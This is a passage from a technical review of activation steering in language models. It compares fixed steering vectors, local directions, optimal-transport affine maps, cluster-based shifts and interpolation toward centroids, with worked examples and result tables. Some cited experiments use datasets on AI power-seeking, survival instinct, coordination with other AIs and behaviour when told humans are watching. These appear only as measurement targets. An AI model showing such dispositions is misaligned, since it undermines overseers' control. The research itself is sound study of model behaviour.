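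In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a local direction. For each activation, they found the 64 nearest activations with the behaviour and moved it towards their mean. They compared this with a difference-in-means vector that moved activations equally far, so any advantage came from the direction. The local direction raised accuracy more on two behaviours, willingness to accept new goals and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, but it didn't help on narcissism.

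Li and colleagues' full method, Steering Vector Fields, trains a small neural network as the score f and steers along its gradient. It applies coordinated pushes at several layers and compares them in a shared lower-dimensional space. To measure backfiring, they report the steerable rate, the share of questions on which steering raises g. The table gives this rate as a percentage for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

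| Behaviour | Fixed vector, one layer | Local direction, one layer | Local directions, coordinated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking | 49.6 | 70.8 | 87.6 |
| Power-seeking | 64.6 | 70.0 | 77.6 |
| Survival instinct | 62.2 | 57.4 | 78.6 |
| Narcissism | 50.2 | 50.2 | 87.6 |

Letting the direction vary at a single layer clearly helped with wealth-seeking and helped slightly with power-seeking. It made no difference to narcissism and lowered the rate for survival instinct, although accuracy on survival instinct rose. Gains were large and consistent only with coordination between layers. For some behaviours, steering at a single layer may not give enough control, however well the direction and distance are chosen.

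Li and colleagues replaced the network with a linear score, whose gradient hardly varies within a layer. Average accuracy on three behaviours fell from 88.5 to 51 per cent, and they take this as evidence that the curved boundary matters. But ordinary fixed vectors, which also use a constant direction, averaged about 70 per cent on these behaviours at the same layers. Something besides the constant direction must have lowered the linear version's accuracy, so this comparison cannot show how much a constant direction reduces accuracy.

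### Answer letters, mixed directions and later layers

Some reversed effects may come from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that the slope often depended on whether A or B, or Yes or No, stood for the behaviour, even though they had balanced the letters in the training examples. The favoured letter was B in a dataset about accepting new goals and A in one about self-awareness. In some datasets these cues accounted for much of the variation between prompts, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

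Such a cue can make half of the prompts appear to backfire even when steering changes the logits in the same way on all of them. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 logits and the answer with the behaviour by 1. It always chooses A, which is the answer with the behaviour in half of the questions. If steering raises the logit of B by 3, it cancels the preference for A, and the model gives the answer with the behaviour every time. But g has fallen from 4 to 1 on every question where A is the answer with the behaviour, so the steerable rate is only 50 per cent.

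The results of Li and colleagues show a similar pattern. With a fixed vector at one layer, the steerable rate for five of their seven behaviours was between 48.2 and 50.2 per cent. For interest in science, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 78.4 per cent although g rose on only 49.8 per cent of questions. A uniform push towards one letter would explain both figures even if the activations did not differ in where they start. Swapping the letters on the same questions would test this explanation. If it is right, the questions that backfired should respond well and the others should backfire.

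A steering vector can also contain features other than the intended one. Braun lists this as one of several possible causes of unreliable steering, along with pushing activations into regions the model never encountered in training. If a vector for confidence also contains some formality, it may work on business letters and fail on casual chat. Removing the formality from v should then fix the failures, whereas changing the coefficient would strengthen or weaken both features. The low similarity between vectors from different training prompts fits this explanation, since they cannot all consist mainly of the same behaviour. However, some of the difference arises because Braun recorded some activations just before the model answered and others at the answer itself, where the model is doing a different task.

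Processing in the remaining layers may also cause some failures. Two activations at the same position relative to the target along v could respond differently because later layers treat the rest of their content differently. The response would then depend on the layer and might not grow linearly with the coefficient. Tan and colleagues found that g often deviated from the fitted line by more than the slope, so the response was far from linear on many prompts. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues observed would also make the response nonlinear, because it would change little until the activation reached a region's border and then change abruptly.

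*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) instead locates the cause in the vector. It multiplies v by the matrix that converts a model's final activation into token scores, then measures the weight the result gives to the intended answer. Across groups of related concepts, this weight had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the increase in that answer's probability in three models. A broader measure of how clearly the concept is organised among the output tokens correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.86 to 0.90. The weight can explain why steering works better for some concepts than others, but it is the same for every prompt, so it cannot explain differences between prompts.

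The explanations differ in which prompts should backfire and in what should help them:

| Explanation | Where steering should backfire | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Undershoot | Nowhere; the effect is only weak | A larger coefficient |
| Overshoot | On prompts that start close to the target's centre or beyond it | A smaller or negative coefficient |
| Sideways miss | Only where the push is also too long | A different direction |
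| Changing direction | Where v points against the local gradient | A direction chosen for each activation |
| Answer-letter cue | Where the disfavoured letter stands for the behaviour | Swapping the letters, which reverses the pattern |
| Mixed direction | Where the other feature works against the behaviour | Removing that feature from v |
| Later layers | On prompts with no common position along v | Steering at another layer |

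### The missing measurement on individual prompts

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to measure each test prompt's projection onto v, or its distance from the target, before steering, and then record whether steering worked on that prompt. A limited literature search found no study that does this. The adaptive rules described earlier come close, since they calculate a projection or a probe score for every activation. For example, RAPTOR's required coefficients vary widely, but they measure the distance to a probe's boundary, not whether steering by a fixed amount would have failed.

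Tan and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They computed a vector under one set of instructions and applied it under another, such as one telling the model that humans were watching it. Vectors tended to work less well when the unsteered model's behaviour differed more between the two sets of instructions. The rank correlation between this difference and the vector's relative effect was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. New instructions change the starting activations, so this is compatible with an effect of the starting point. But the correlations are across whole datasets, based on their average output, and the instructions may also change how later layers respond.

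*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict from a model's internal states whether an individual steering attempt will succeed, before the model has written its full answer. It cites several studies in which a constant coefficient steered some inputs too much and others too little. Accurate predictions would indicate that the internal states contain information about success. They would support overshoot or undershoot as the explanation for failures only if the predictor relied on the distance to a target region, and it could just as well rely on the topic, the answer format or the model's initial preference.

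## Why a translation leaves the spread unchanged, and which maps change it

So far we have counted steering as successful whenever an activation lands inside the target region. A stricter criterion is that the steered activations have the same distribution as those of a model that shows the behaviour without steering. Adding a fixed vector can shift the mean of the activations to match the target's mean, but it leaves their spread unchanged.

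Let the source activations have mean m₁ and covariance Σ₁. Adding v to every activation moves the mean to m₁ + v but leaves the differences between activations unchanged. The covariance depends only on these differences, so it is still Σ₁. The gaps between clusters and all other features of the distribution's shape also stay the same.

### The least movement between two distributions

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that measures how far apart two distributions are by the least movement needed to turn one into the other. In its most common form, the distance W between the distributions is the square root of the smallest possible average of D², where D is the distance each point moves.

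Suppose the source has two equally common activations, at 0 and 4, and the target has two, at 9 and 11. Sending 0 to 9 and 4 to 11 gives squared distances of 81 and 49, an average of 65. Sending 0 to 11 and 4 to 9 gives 121 and 25, an average of 73. The first plan, which keeps the points in order, has the smaller average, so W is √65, or about 8.06.

The best translation adds 8, which moves the source points to 8 and 12. The means now agree, but each point is still 1 unit from its destination, so the cost of 65 consists of 64 for the difference in means and 1 for the difference in spread. The same split holds for any two distributions with means m₁ and m₂, because Im and Li's error formula for contrasting pairs applies to any plan that pairs source points with target points. The best translation is therefore m₂ − m₁, and no choice of v reduces the part of the cost that remains after the means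 agree.

For Gaussian distributions, the rest has an exact formula, which Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, apply to steering:

W² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂) − 2 tr((Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr(Σ₁) is the total variance of the source over all coordinates. The matrix Σ₁^½ squares to Σ₁. The three trace terms sum to zero exactly when the covariances are equal. If both clouds are stretched along the same perpendicular axes, this sum equals the total of (σ₁ − σ₂)² over the axes, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the source and target standard deviations along each axis.

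This covariance remainder depends on the shape of the spread as well as its size. Suppose the source has a standard deviation of 2 from east to west and 1 from north to south, and the target has the reverse. Their total variances are equal, but the best translation still leaves a distance of √(1 + 1), or about 1.4. Small mismatches along many axes can also leave a large distance. A difference of 1.5 in standard deviation leaves a distance of 1.5 if it occurs along one axis and 15 if it occurs along each of a hundred.

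### An affine map that changes the spread

To remove the remainder, the displacement has to depend on the starting point. For two Gaussians, the cheapest map is

T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), with A = Σ₁^−½ (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ Σ₁^−½

This affine map takes an activation's deviation from the source mean, stretches or shrinks it with the matrix A, and adds the result to the target mean. The formula for A ensures that the steered activations have covariance Σ₂. Subtracting x shows how far each activation moves:

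T(x) − x = (m₂ − m₁) + (A − I)(x − m₁)

Here I is the identity matrix and m₂ − m₁ is the difference-in-means vector. The other term is a correction that grows with the activation's distance from the source mean and can point in a different direction for each activation. It can therefore reduce spread at right angles to the steering vector, which scaling that vector by a separate coefficient for each input cannot do. If the two covariances are equal, A equals I and the correction disappears, so T is a translation by m₂ − m₁. Difference-in-means steering is therefore the optimal transport map between two Gaussians with equal covariances.

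Suppose a one-dimensional source has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5. The squared distance between them is 10² + 1.5² = 102.25. A translation by 10 removes 100 of this, or 98 per cent, and leaves 2.25, which is a distance of 1.5. But only 38 per cent of the activations then land between 9 and 11, within two target standard deviations of the target mean. The affine map T(x) = 10 + 0.25x, where A = 0.5/2 = 0.25, brings 95 per cent into that range.

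| Start | After adding 10 | After T(x) = 10 + 0.25x | Distance T moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| −2 | 8 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 7 |

A large difference in means can account for most of the distance between two distributions even when the spread determines how many activations land in the target region. Whether real activations differ in spread has to be measured. Braun found that activations with and without the behaviour have similarly shaped distributions along the steering vector, so a correction to the spread would mostly have to act in other directions.

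### Matching means, then covariances

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives both maps by minimising the average squared distance that activations move, using affine maps that alter only the activations with an unwanted attribute. If the altered activations must have the same mean as the others, the solution is the difference-in-means translation. Equal means are necessary and sufficient to prevent every linear classifier from separating the two groups better than chance. If the covariances must match as well, the solution is the affine map T.

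The proof also includes the false claim that the two requirements alone determine the map. In the example with the east–west source, a quarter turn about the mean also matches the covariances, but it moves the points by an average squared distance of 10, compared with 2 for the affine map. The formula is still correct, but only because the map it gives also minimises movement.

To test both maps, Singh and colleagues used short online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They moved the activations of men's biographies towards those of women's biographies, then trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. For each profession, they measured the gap between men and women in the share of people the classifier identified correctly. The table gives the typical gap (the root mean square over professions) in percentage points.

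| Model | Unaltered | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 15.5 | 14.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-2 | 16.8 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.3 | 13.9 | 8.5 |

Matching the covariances reduced the gap in all three models, and accuracy on professions fell by at most 1.6 points. In BERT and Llama 2, matching the means alone had little effect, so the spread of the activations must have carried information linked to gender that a translation did not remove.

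After the full match, the activations also stopped clustering by gender. About 52 per cent of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender label, which is what chance would produce in a dataset where 52 per cent of the biographies are men's. The average squared distance between two independent activations from the altered group is 2 tr(Σ₁). Once the means agree, the average squared distance between an activation from the altered group and one from the other group is tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂). A translation leaves these two averages different unless the total variances already agree, whereas T makes them equal.

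The extra step didn't always help. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets in two American dialects and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated. Both maps reduced the gap between dialects by similar amounts, and matching only the means left a smaller gap in seven of the ten versions of the dataset.

Both experiments train a classifier on altered activations, so they don't test what a model writes. Singh and colleagues tested this by steering GPT-2 Large away from toxic language. They fitted the maps to comments labelled toxic or non-toxic by people, and applied them at every generation step to final-layer activations closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The model continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and an automated tool rated the results. Without steering, 25 per cent of the completions were toxic, compared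 with 16 per cent after matching the means and 9 per cent after matching the covariances too. The text became less natural as toxicity fell. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a larger model predicts it, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the translation and to 30.7 with the affine map.

The affine map did much more damage when applied to every activation, toxic or not. The toxic share fell to 3 per cent, but the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 22.6 to 54.0. A translation applied to every activation raised it only to 23.7. The reason may be that a translation moves all activations equally far, while the correction in T, (A − I)(x − m₁), grows with distance from the toxic mean, so activations unlike the ones used to fit the map can move a long way. A reliable rule for when to steer therefore matters more for an affine map than for a fixed vector.

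### Clusters that need different shifts

An affine map applies the same matrix A everywhere, which suits a single Gaussian cloud but not necessarily a source made of several clusters, like the regions that Shafran and colleagues fitted. Suppose the source has two equally large clusters centred at (0, 0) and (0, 10), the target has two centred at (10, 2) and (10, 8), and all four have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. Adding the difference in means, (10, 0), leaves the centre of each source cluster 2 units, or four standard deviations, from the nearest target centre. A different coefficient wouldn't help, because scaling the vector changes only the first coordinate and the remaining gap is in the second.

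Shifting one cluster by (10, 2) and the other by (10, −2) solves the problem exactly. The affine map also brings the centres almost into place, but it does so by shrinking everything in the north–south direction, which narrows each cluster's standard deviation in that direction from the correct 0.5 to about 0.3. A source's total spread consists of the spread within its clusters and the spread between their centres. Shifting each cluster separately changes only the spread between centres.

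Abdullaev and colleagues build such shifts in a method called CHaRS. A standard algorithm divides the source activations into clusters with centres aᵢ and the target activations into clusters with centres bⱼ. Optimal transport then matches them. It produces a table of weights Pᵢⱼ that give the share of all activations to send from source cluster i to target cluster j. The cost of each match is the squared distance between the centres, and an added term keeps the matching soft, so a source cluster can divide its activations among several targets. For a new activation x, the method averages the shifts between all pairs of clusters:

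x' = x + α × weighted average of (bⱼ − aᵢ)

Each pair's weight is proportional to Pᵢⱼ × exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²), so source clusters near x count more. The direction and length of the push both depend on x and change smoothly from one cluster to the next.

How much they change depends on σ, which Abdullaev and colleagues take from the median squared distance between x and the source centres. In the two-cluster example, with each source cluster matched to its nearest target cluster, the activation (0, 0) has squared distances of 0 and 100 to the source centres. If σ² is their median, 50, the activation's own cluster gets 73 per cent of the weight and the other gets 27 per cent. The average shift is then (10, 0.92), which leaves the activation about 1.1 units from its target centre, compared with 2 units under a single vector. Blending the shifts therefore corrects only part of the error. Soft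 matching has a similar effect, because the average of two target centres can lie in the gap between them.

In their toxicity experiment, Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, which learns an affine map from toxic to neutral activations. Both methods steered one layer after another. The table gives the percentage of continuations, generated from 1,000 prompts, that a language model judged toxic.

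| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

CHaRS had the lowest figure in every model, although in Gemma the difference was smaller than the reported variation. In all three models, it did slightly worse than Linear-AcT on general language measures, with higher perplexity on Wikipedia and MMLU exam scores up to 1.1 points lower. Abdullaev and colleagues nevertheless write that the method doesn't reduce general language ability.

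They also steered FLUX.1, an image generator, towards two visual styles. They fitted the shifts to 512 captions with and without style tags, then asked 44 people to choose between images from CHaRS and Linear-AcT. For the sketch style, participants preferred CHaRS in 79 per cent of style comparisons and 63 per cent of content comparisons. For cyberpunk, the figures were 54 and 60 per cent. This difference between the two styles suggests that the benefit of separate shifts depends on the concept.

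### Choosing one direction per input

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects a single direction for each activation instead of blending several. It steers individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, each with its own smaller activation. In each selected head, it divides the activations with the behaviour into two to six clusters, and those without it into the same number. It then pairs the clusters one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity among the directions between paired centres. CHaRS instead favours matches that keep the movement short.

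As the model generates text, one version of IDEEA uses the direction for the cluster nearest the current activation. Another, called min-perp, picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to that activation, to preserve as much of its original meaning as possible. The length of the push doesn't seem to adapt, because the only scaling Wang and colleagues describe sets each direction to length 1 and multiplies it by a coefficient and the head's standard deviation. An activation whose nearest cluster already shows the behaviour therefore gets as long a push as any other, which could make it overshoot.

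The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues fitted the directions on half the questions, tested six models on the other half, and chose the settings by cross-validation. Two judge models rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The score combines both ratings because a model could otherwise do well by declining to answer.

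Min-perp raised the score by an average of 34 per cent across the six models, relative to the unsteered model, and the nearest-cluster version raised it by 28.5 per cent. ITI, which steers selected heads with one difference-in-means direction each, raised it by 16 per cent. In Llama 2 7B, ITI increased the share of uninformative answers from 37 to 45 per cent, while min-perp cut it to 15 per cent. But in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, min-perp scored slightly below ITI.

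Much of the average gain comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled under min-perp, from 0.28 to 0.57. Without this model, the average gain would be about 20 per cent for min-perp, 21 per cent for SEA and 6 per cent for ITI. SEA replaces each activation with the sum of two projections. It uses the same projections for every input, but how far and in which direction they move an activation depends on where it starts. On the other five models, one fixed map of this kind did about as well on average as choosing among cluster directions.

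Wang and colleagues gave each activation more freedom by dropping the pairing and steering from the nearest cluster without the behaviour to the nearest cluster with it. This scored lower than the nearest-cluster version in all six models. Some agreement between directions therefore seems to help, perhaps because it averages out errors in the individual centres.

A good fixed direction can also beat several directions. To reduce toxicity, Wang and colleagues fitted directions to safe and unsafe answers, then tested Llama 3 8B on a separate set of malicious prompts. The share of safe responses was 74 per cent without steering, 79 per cent with ITI, 85 per cent with the nearest-cluster version and 92 per cent with a single sparse autoencoder direction. On the same model, however, steering with a sparse autoencoder direction lowered the TruthfulQA score.

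### How much data a covariance needs

The affine map requires far more information than a vector because it depends on two full covariance matrices. In 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix estimated from 500 activations has zero variance in at least 3,597 directions, because 500 points minus their mean span at most 499 dimensions. The formula for A uses the inverse of Σ₁, which doesn't exist in this case.

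The covariance estimate can be unreliable even with more examples than dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and an engineer collects 8,192 activations, twice the number of dimensions. The estimated variances along the covariance matrix's main axes then range from about 0.09 to 2.9, by the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. If the engineer estimates both covariances this way, the map will stretch some directions and shrink others even when the two true distributions have the same shape and a translation would have been perfect.

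Simplifying the covariance reduces the problem but loses information. Singh and colleagues reduced the biography activations from Llama 2 to 768 dimensions first, so their test provides little evidence about estimating the full matrix. Abdullaev and colleagues avoided full covariances in CHaRS because these would be noisy and slow to use, and assumed that matched clusters have equal covariances. They also tried estimating a separate variance for each coordinate in each cluster, which ignores how coordinates vary together. This brought no improvement, and they suggest that too few samples may be the reason.

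Cluster centres must also be estimated from data. If activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in 4,096 directions, the average of 500 of them lies about 2.9 units from the true mean. Dividing them into ten clusters of 50 raises the typical error of each centre to about 9 units. More clusters are worthwhile only if the required shifts differ by more than this added error.

### Matching a distribution and placing each input

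A map can match the target distribution perfectly and still send individual inputs to the wrong place. In the earlier example on a line, the map 10 − 0.25x produces the same target distribution as 10 + 0.25x, but it reverses the order of the activations. Minimising movement rules this map out, but the nearest part of the target isn't necessarily the right one for a prompt. If the target cluster nearest to a medical question consists of cheerful answers about cooking, the plan with the least movement may send the question there.

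A map that matches only the mean and covariance can also place activations in gaps in the target. Suppose the target consists of two narrow clusters, from 8.8 to 9.2 and from 10.8 to 11.2, and the source is Gaussian with almost the same mean (10) and standard deviation (1). The affine map then leaves the source almost unchanged, and only about 19 per cent of the activations lie inside the two clusters.

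If the source is narrower than the target, matching the spread can even reduce the share of activations that land in the target region. Suppose the source has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the target has one of 2. A translation brings practically every activation within two target standard deviations of the target mean, whereas the affine map spreads them out until 5 per cent lie outside. Wang and colleagues show a similar case in a two-dimensional view of one attention head in Llama 2. A single shift moved the activations into the region of truthful answers but covered only part of it, while two cluster directions covered more. The wider coverage matches the target distribution better, but in that view it was not needed to bring the activations into the region.

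## Moving towards a point instead of along a direction

Affine maps and cluster shifts need covariances or matched clusters, which take many examples to estimate. Interpolation needs only one point μ inside the target region, such as its centroid. It moves every activation the same fraction α of the way to that point:

x' = (1 − α)x + αμ

At α = 0 the activation stays where it is, and at α = 1 it lands on μ. The displacement is

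x' − x = α(μ − x)

so a single constant α gives each activation its own direction and distance. Activations far from μ move a long way, and activations on opposite sides of μ move in opposite directions. Interpolation is the special case of an affine map that shrinks all directions equally.

### Why one coefficient is enough

Subtracting μ from both sides of the first formula gives

x' − μ = (1 − α)(x − μ)

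so the distance to μ shrinks by the factor 1 − α, wherever the activation starts. Suppose the target is a ball of radius r around μ, and every activation starts within a distance D of μ. After steering, none is farther away than (1 − α)D. This is at most r, and all activations are inside the ball, when

α ≥ 1 − r/D

With D = 10 and r = 2, α = 0.8 is enough, whatever the number of dimensions.

In the earlier example in the plane, the ball has centre (10, 0) and radius 2. The farthest of the three starting points is 10.44 units from the centre, so α must be at least 0.81. The table uses α = 0.85.

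| Start | Displacement | End | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (8.5, −0.85) | (8.5, 0.15) | 1.51 |
| (4, 1) | (5.1, −0.85) | (9.1, 0.15) | 0.91 |
| (0, 3) | (8.5, −2.55) | (8.5, 0.45) | 1.57 |

All three end inside the ball, including (0, 3), which no multiple of the steering vector could bring in.

Moving towards μ works for any convex target that contains it, not only a ball. The line from x to μ stays inside such a target once it enters. The values of α that work for each activation therefore form a range that ends at 1, so the ranges always overlap and no α up to 1 can overshoot.

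The guarantee depends on choosing μ well. If μ lies a distance e from the ball's true centre, and e is less than r, the sufficient coefficient α rises to 1 − (r − e)/D. In the example with D = 10 and r = 2, an error of 1 unit raises α from 0.8 to 0.9. If μ lies outside the target, strong interpolation moves all the activations close to the same point outside the target.

Interpolation helps most when the target restricts many directions. In the earlier example with a Gaussian source and ten restricted directions, the best translation brought 5 per cent of activations into the ball, and separate coefficients brought in 9 per cent. If the source's mean lies 10 units from the ball's centre, interpolation with α = 0.834 brings in about 95 per cent.

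### What the contraction costs

Interpolation also moves the activations closer to each other. For any two activations x and y,

x' − y' = (1 − α)(x − y)

At α = 0.8, interpolation shrinks every difference between activations by four fifths. Some of those differences kept activations out of the target region, but others encode what the prompt is about, which language it uses or what the model has already written.

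For any α below 1, anyone who knows α and μ can recover x exactly from x', so the information is still present. But the later layers were trained on differences of normal size, and they now receive differences a fifth as large. They can also get information about the prompt from earlier tokens through attention, unless the engineer has contracted those activations too.

Part of this loss is avoidable. The activation farthest from μ determines the shared coefficient, so closer activations move more than they need to. For example, an activation 4 units away needs only α = 0.5 to reach a ball of radius 2. A separate coefficient of 1 − r/‖x − μ‖ for each activation outside the ball would move it just to the edge, and activations already inside would get a coefficient of zero. This rule requires knowing r and leaves no margin for error.

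A single α also controls both how far the mean moves and how much the spread shrinks. In the example with ten directions, interpolation has to shrink the differences between activations to 17 per cent of their original size before 95 per cent of activations fit in the ball. Translating the source's mean to the ball's centre first and then shrinking the spread fits the same share while keeping differences at 47 per cent of their original size.

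If the target is a cylinder, interpolation needlessly shrinks differences between activations in directions the cylinder does not restrict. An engineer who knew the restricted directions could use x' = x + αP(μ − x), where P again keeps only those directions. This leaves differences in the other directions unchanged.

### Stopping between two regions

With α below 1, an activation stops between its starting point and μ, and the model may never produce such activations without steering. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example with activations whose next-token predictions form a bell curve over numbers. One set of activations gives curves centred on 300, another gives curves centred on 700, and the aim is to steer the first set so that its curves are centred on 500. Adding a multiple of the difference between the two sets' mean activations moved the centre to 500, but the predictions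 had a large variance and no longer formed the intended bell curve.

*The Shape of Beliefs* attributes this to natural activations lying along a curved surface while steering follows a straight line. On a circle of radius 10, for example, the midpoint of the straight line between two points a quarter turn apart is about 2.9 units inside the circle. Interpolating from 300 towards the centroid for 700 would follow almost the same straight line and have the same problem. Interpolating towards the centroid for 500 would avoid the problem if α were close to 1, but it would also remove most differences between inputs.

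*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces the straight line with a learned path. A network supplies a velocity at each point, and the activation follows it in several small steps. With ten steps, the paths for different concepts started in a shared direction, bent sharply and then entered separate regions. The paper concludes that effective steering requires curved interventions in several steps. However, the remaining layers receive only the endpoint, so one straight jump to the same endpoint would have the same effect. Because the paths bend, a weak push towards a concept has a different overall direction from a strong one, at least for this learned method. With a fixed vector or interpolation towards a fixed point, the direction for a given activation is the same at every strength.

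### Steering towards the centroids of fitted regions

Shafran and colleagues tested interpolation on language models, using the centroids of their MFA regions as μ. They move activations towards a centroid because they treat it as a location, and they add the loadings because they treat them as displacements. In one Llama region about superheroes, moving towards the centroid promotes words such as "Superman", "Batman" and "Gotham". Adding one of the loadings separately promotes "Warner", "Nolan" and "films".

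Their benchmark covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they drew 250 random centroids from each MFA and 250 random SAE features. The model continued the words "I think that" with up to 50 tokens. According to the main text, they tried 15 coefficients, but the appendix lists 14, ranging from 0.15 to 0.80 for interpolation and from 0.4 to 100 for addition. They sampled eight completions at each coefficient, and GPT-4o-mini rated these for concept and fluency on the 0-to-2 scales of *AxBench*. Each centroid or feature's final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best-scoring coefficient.

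Shafran and colleagues compared the centroids with four alternatives:

- SAE features, which they added with a positive or a negative sign, whichever scored better.
- Difference-in-means vectors, built from 144 examples per concept as in *AxBench*.
- ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for each concept on labelled data and adds it to the activations.
- Prompting, with a sentence that announces the concept before "I think that".

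Centroids scored higher than SAE features and difference-in-means vectors in most settings. They roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, where weaker results at layer 8 lowered the average. Using more regions did not consistently improve scores. Prompting and ReFT-r1 scored higher than the centroids. ReFT-r1 adds a fixed vector, so translation in a well-trained direction did better on this benchmark than interpolation towards a centroid.

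The methods also steered towards different concepts. Each centroid's target was a description of its own region, while the SAE features and difference-in-means vectors shared labels from a public database, and ReFT-r1 used a third set. If the centroids' descriptions are easier to match, centroids would score higher even with equally good steering. Picking the best coefficient on the same completions used for scoring also inflates every result, but this doesn't favour the centroids over SAE features, which had twice as many chances because both signs were tried.

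The centroids scored better overall because their concept ratings were higher, though their fluency ratings were usually lower. The table gives the average fluency rating at the coefficient with the best final score.

| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Difference in means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
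| Prompting | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Centroids, 1,000 regions | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Centroids, 32,000 regions | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The main drawback of interpolation is that it loses information from the prompt, which fluency doesn't measure. A prompt such as "I think that" contains almost no information to lose, and neither rating depends on whether the text answers a question. A model that retained nothing from its prompt could still get full marks by writing fluently about the concept.

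### Adding a centroid and interpolating towards it

To choose between addition and interpolation, Shafran and colleagues compared them at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. They tested both operations on 100 centroids from the MFA with 32,000 regions and on 100 SAE features, none of which they used in the main benchmark. The table gives the mean final scores and standard deviations.

| Steering with | Interpolation | Addition |
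|---|---|---|
| Centroids | 0.24 ± 0.20 | 0.124 ± 0.14 |
| SAE features | 0.177 ± 0.19 | 0.195 ± 0.21 |

The maximum is 2, so all four means are low. The standard deviations are about as large as the means, so results varied greatly from one centroid or feature to the next. If the groups, each of 100, are treated as independent, the difference for centroids is almost five standard errors, far more than chance would usually produce, while the difference for SAE features is only 0.6. These figures don't support Shafran and colleagues' claim that interpolation sharply degraded SAE steering.

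They conclude that centroids mainly encode an absolute position, to which addition is poorly suited. Rearranging the formula for interpolation gives a reason for doubt:

(1 − α)x + αμ = (1 − α)(x + βμ), with β = α/(1 − α)

Interpolating towards a centroid gives the activation the same direction as adding β times the centroid, but a different length. At α = 0.5, for example, interpolation is equivalent to adding the whole centroid and then halving the result. Each layer rescales an activation before using it, so the next layer works with practically the same input either way.

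The activation's length matters because each later layer adds its output at the original scale. If interpolation has halved the activation's length, these additions are twice as large relative to it. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the effects of direction and length separately. It found that direction carries most of the information about a concept but that length also plays an important part, so it recommends controlling the two separately. Interpolation could therefore score better because it shortens the activation, even if centroids don't work as locations.

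The range of coefficients may also have contributed. Shafran and colleagues say they added the centroids with "the same α values as above", which could refer to either of their lists. If they used the interpolation values, addition stopped at β = 0.80. That corresponds to interpolation at α = 0.44, and six of the fourteen interpolation values were higher. If they used the list from 0.4 to 100, only seven of its fourteen values correspond to interpolation strengths between 0.15 and 0.80. In either case, there were fewer chances to find a good strength for addition.

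### The translation missing from the comparison

The additive test used the centroid itself as the steering vector. A better choice would have been the centroid minus the mean of the source, which is the difference-in-means vector. The choice matters because a model's activations typically share a large common component. Write b for this component, p for the part of an activation that is specific to its prompt, and f for the part of a centroid that is specific to its concept, so that x = b + p and μ = b + f. The three operations then give:

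| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Add β times the centroid | (1 + β)b + p + βf |
| Interpolate towards the centroid | b + (1 − α)p + αf |
| Add α times the centroid minus b | b + p + αf |

Adding the centroid enlarges the common component, which carries no information about the concept. Interpolation leaves the common component at its normal size but weakens the part specific to the prompt. Only the third operation adds the concept while preserving both other parts, but the comparison did not include it.

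Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, measured how much subtracting the common component helps. They estimated that component by averaging activations over a sample of general training text. In GPT-2 XL, they also averaged activations separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and found the tokens each average promoted most. All three genres gave nearly the same list, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "immense", until the common component was subtracted. Fantasy then gave "enchanted" and "magical", and sports gave "victorious" and "triumph".

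In another test, Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-J-6B to perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. At layer 15, the subtraction raised accuracy from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from the capital and translation tasks, and the subtraction did not help at every layer. These results concern other models and tasks, so we can't tell from them what the subtraction would have done for Shafran and colleagues' centroids. But a gain of this size could plausibly close much of the gap between 0.124 and 0.24.

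### One prompt, one starting point

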